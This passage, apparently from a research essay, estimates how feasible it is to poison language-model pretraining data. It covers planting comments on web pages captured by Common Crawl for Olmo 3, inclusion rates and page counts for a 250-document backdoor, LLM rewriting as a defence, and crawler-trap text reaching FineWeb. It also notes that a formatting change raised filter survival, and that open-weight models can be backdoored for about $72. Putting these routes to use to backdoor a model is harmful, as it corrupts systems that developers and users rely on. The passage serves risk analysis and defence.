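For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies 97 per cent of the documents available for Olmo 3's corpus. For the other two, they replaced existing comments in the stored pages with their own text and ran the pages through Olmo 3's extraction and filtering tools. They posted nothing on real websites. The filters passed 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments and 5.5 per cent of the altered pages, so the planted text made little difference. The team also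 examined whether text could be planted through advertisements, and found that advertisement text does not reach the archive.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. The estimate may be too high because it includes pages without comment sections. An attacker who skipped those would need to post only about 6,300 comments. It may also be too low because the planted comments averaged under 40 words, or about 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens per document in the backdoor experiment. If the number of tokens matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus and would have to post more than 200,000. Hu and colleagues' agents did not respond to 250 short documents at all. The estimate also covers only one set of filters, and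 websites may block automated comments that the simulation let through.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training, which removes many backdoors as a side effect. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish survived in 1.2 per cent of the documents, the cue for obeying harmful requests in 6.7 per cent, and claims that one company is better than another in 65 per cent. Rewriting is therefore a strong defence against gibberish backdoors, the only kind for which researchers have measured the 250-document threshold, but a weak one against fluent opinions. However, fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the preference for one company in the team's larger models.

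Planted text has already reached web data used for pretraining. Some opponents of AI run services that feed crawlers wrong or meaningless text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for this text and found 564 distinct documents from three sites in crawls from January to June 2026. A page from an earlier crawl had entered FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. Five other sites that people had named online had contributed nothing, for reasons such as blocking AI crawlers or limiting requests.

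The same team ran samples through four public filtering pipelines. Between 0 and 6.7 per cent of the meaningless text from two of the crawler traps got through. Fluent text with false statements survived at rates of 0.1, 13 or 51 per cent, depending on the pipeline. Code from the same service passed at a rate of 93.6 per cent, almost as often as real code, although two thirds of a hand-checked sample contained errors. A trivial formatting change raised the survival rate of one trap's text from 16 to 92 per cent. These filters evidently select documents by form and do not check whether they are true.

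This text contained scattered errors with no common cue or response, so none of it was a backdoor. There is no reason to expect 250 such documents to teach a model anything in particular. The finding shows that outsiders can get text into the data, but the amount so far is tiny.

### What a developer controls and an outsider doesn't

A developer chooses the stage of training, the number of documents, their order and the learning rate, and can test the model and try again. An outsider has to publish text and wait for a crawler to collect it. They cannot see whether the text ended up in the training data, and can test its effect only after the developer releases the model, perhaps a year later.

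These handicaps matter less for a backdoor than they seem to. Developers shuffle pretraining data, which spreads planted documents evenly, and the fine-tuning attacks by Souly and colleagues worked best when the poisoned data was spread that way. Post-training is a bigger obstacle because the outsider has no influence over it, although Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived light post-training.

These handicaps probably prevent an outsider from changing a general disposition. If the change takes 1 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, an outsider needs about 35 million documents of 1,680 tokens. At an inclusion rate of 0.13 per cent, they would have to plant text on some 26 billion pages, about a ninth as many as Beam's developers collected. A developer could write the same amount of text for about $30,000, or might get most of the effect from text added late in training that costs $250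 to write. Graf and colleagues point out that the same amount of planted text makes up a larger share of the data in languages with little text online, so an outsider's chances are better there.

Some people fall between these two, with partial access. Beam's developers got some of their pages from outside suppliers, and companies often hire contractors to write fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate such contractors, but that few researchers have studied how practical this is. A supplier does not have to get past a web crawler, and can deliver long, clean documents to a training stage where a few hundred examples are a noticeable share of the data.

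Open weights remove the remaining barriers, because anyone can download the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and add the short late training stage that Tice and colleagues tested. That stage is a billion tokens, which takes about 36 chip-hours, or $72, at the speed the Olmo 3 team reports. Writing the documents costs more than training on them, but the two together cost less than paying three people to read a sample of the documents.
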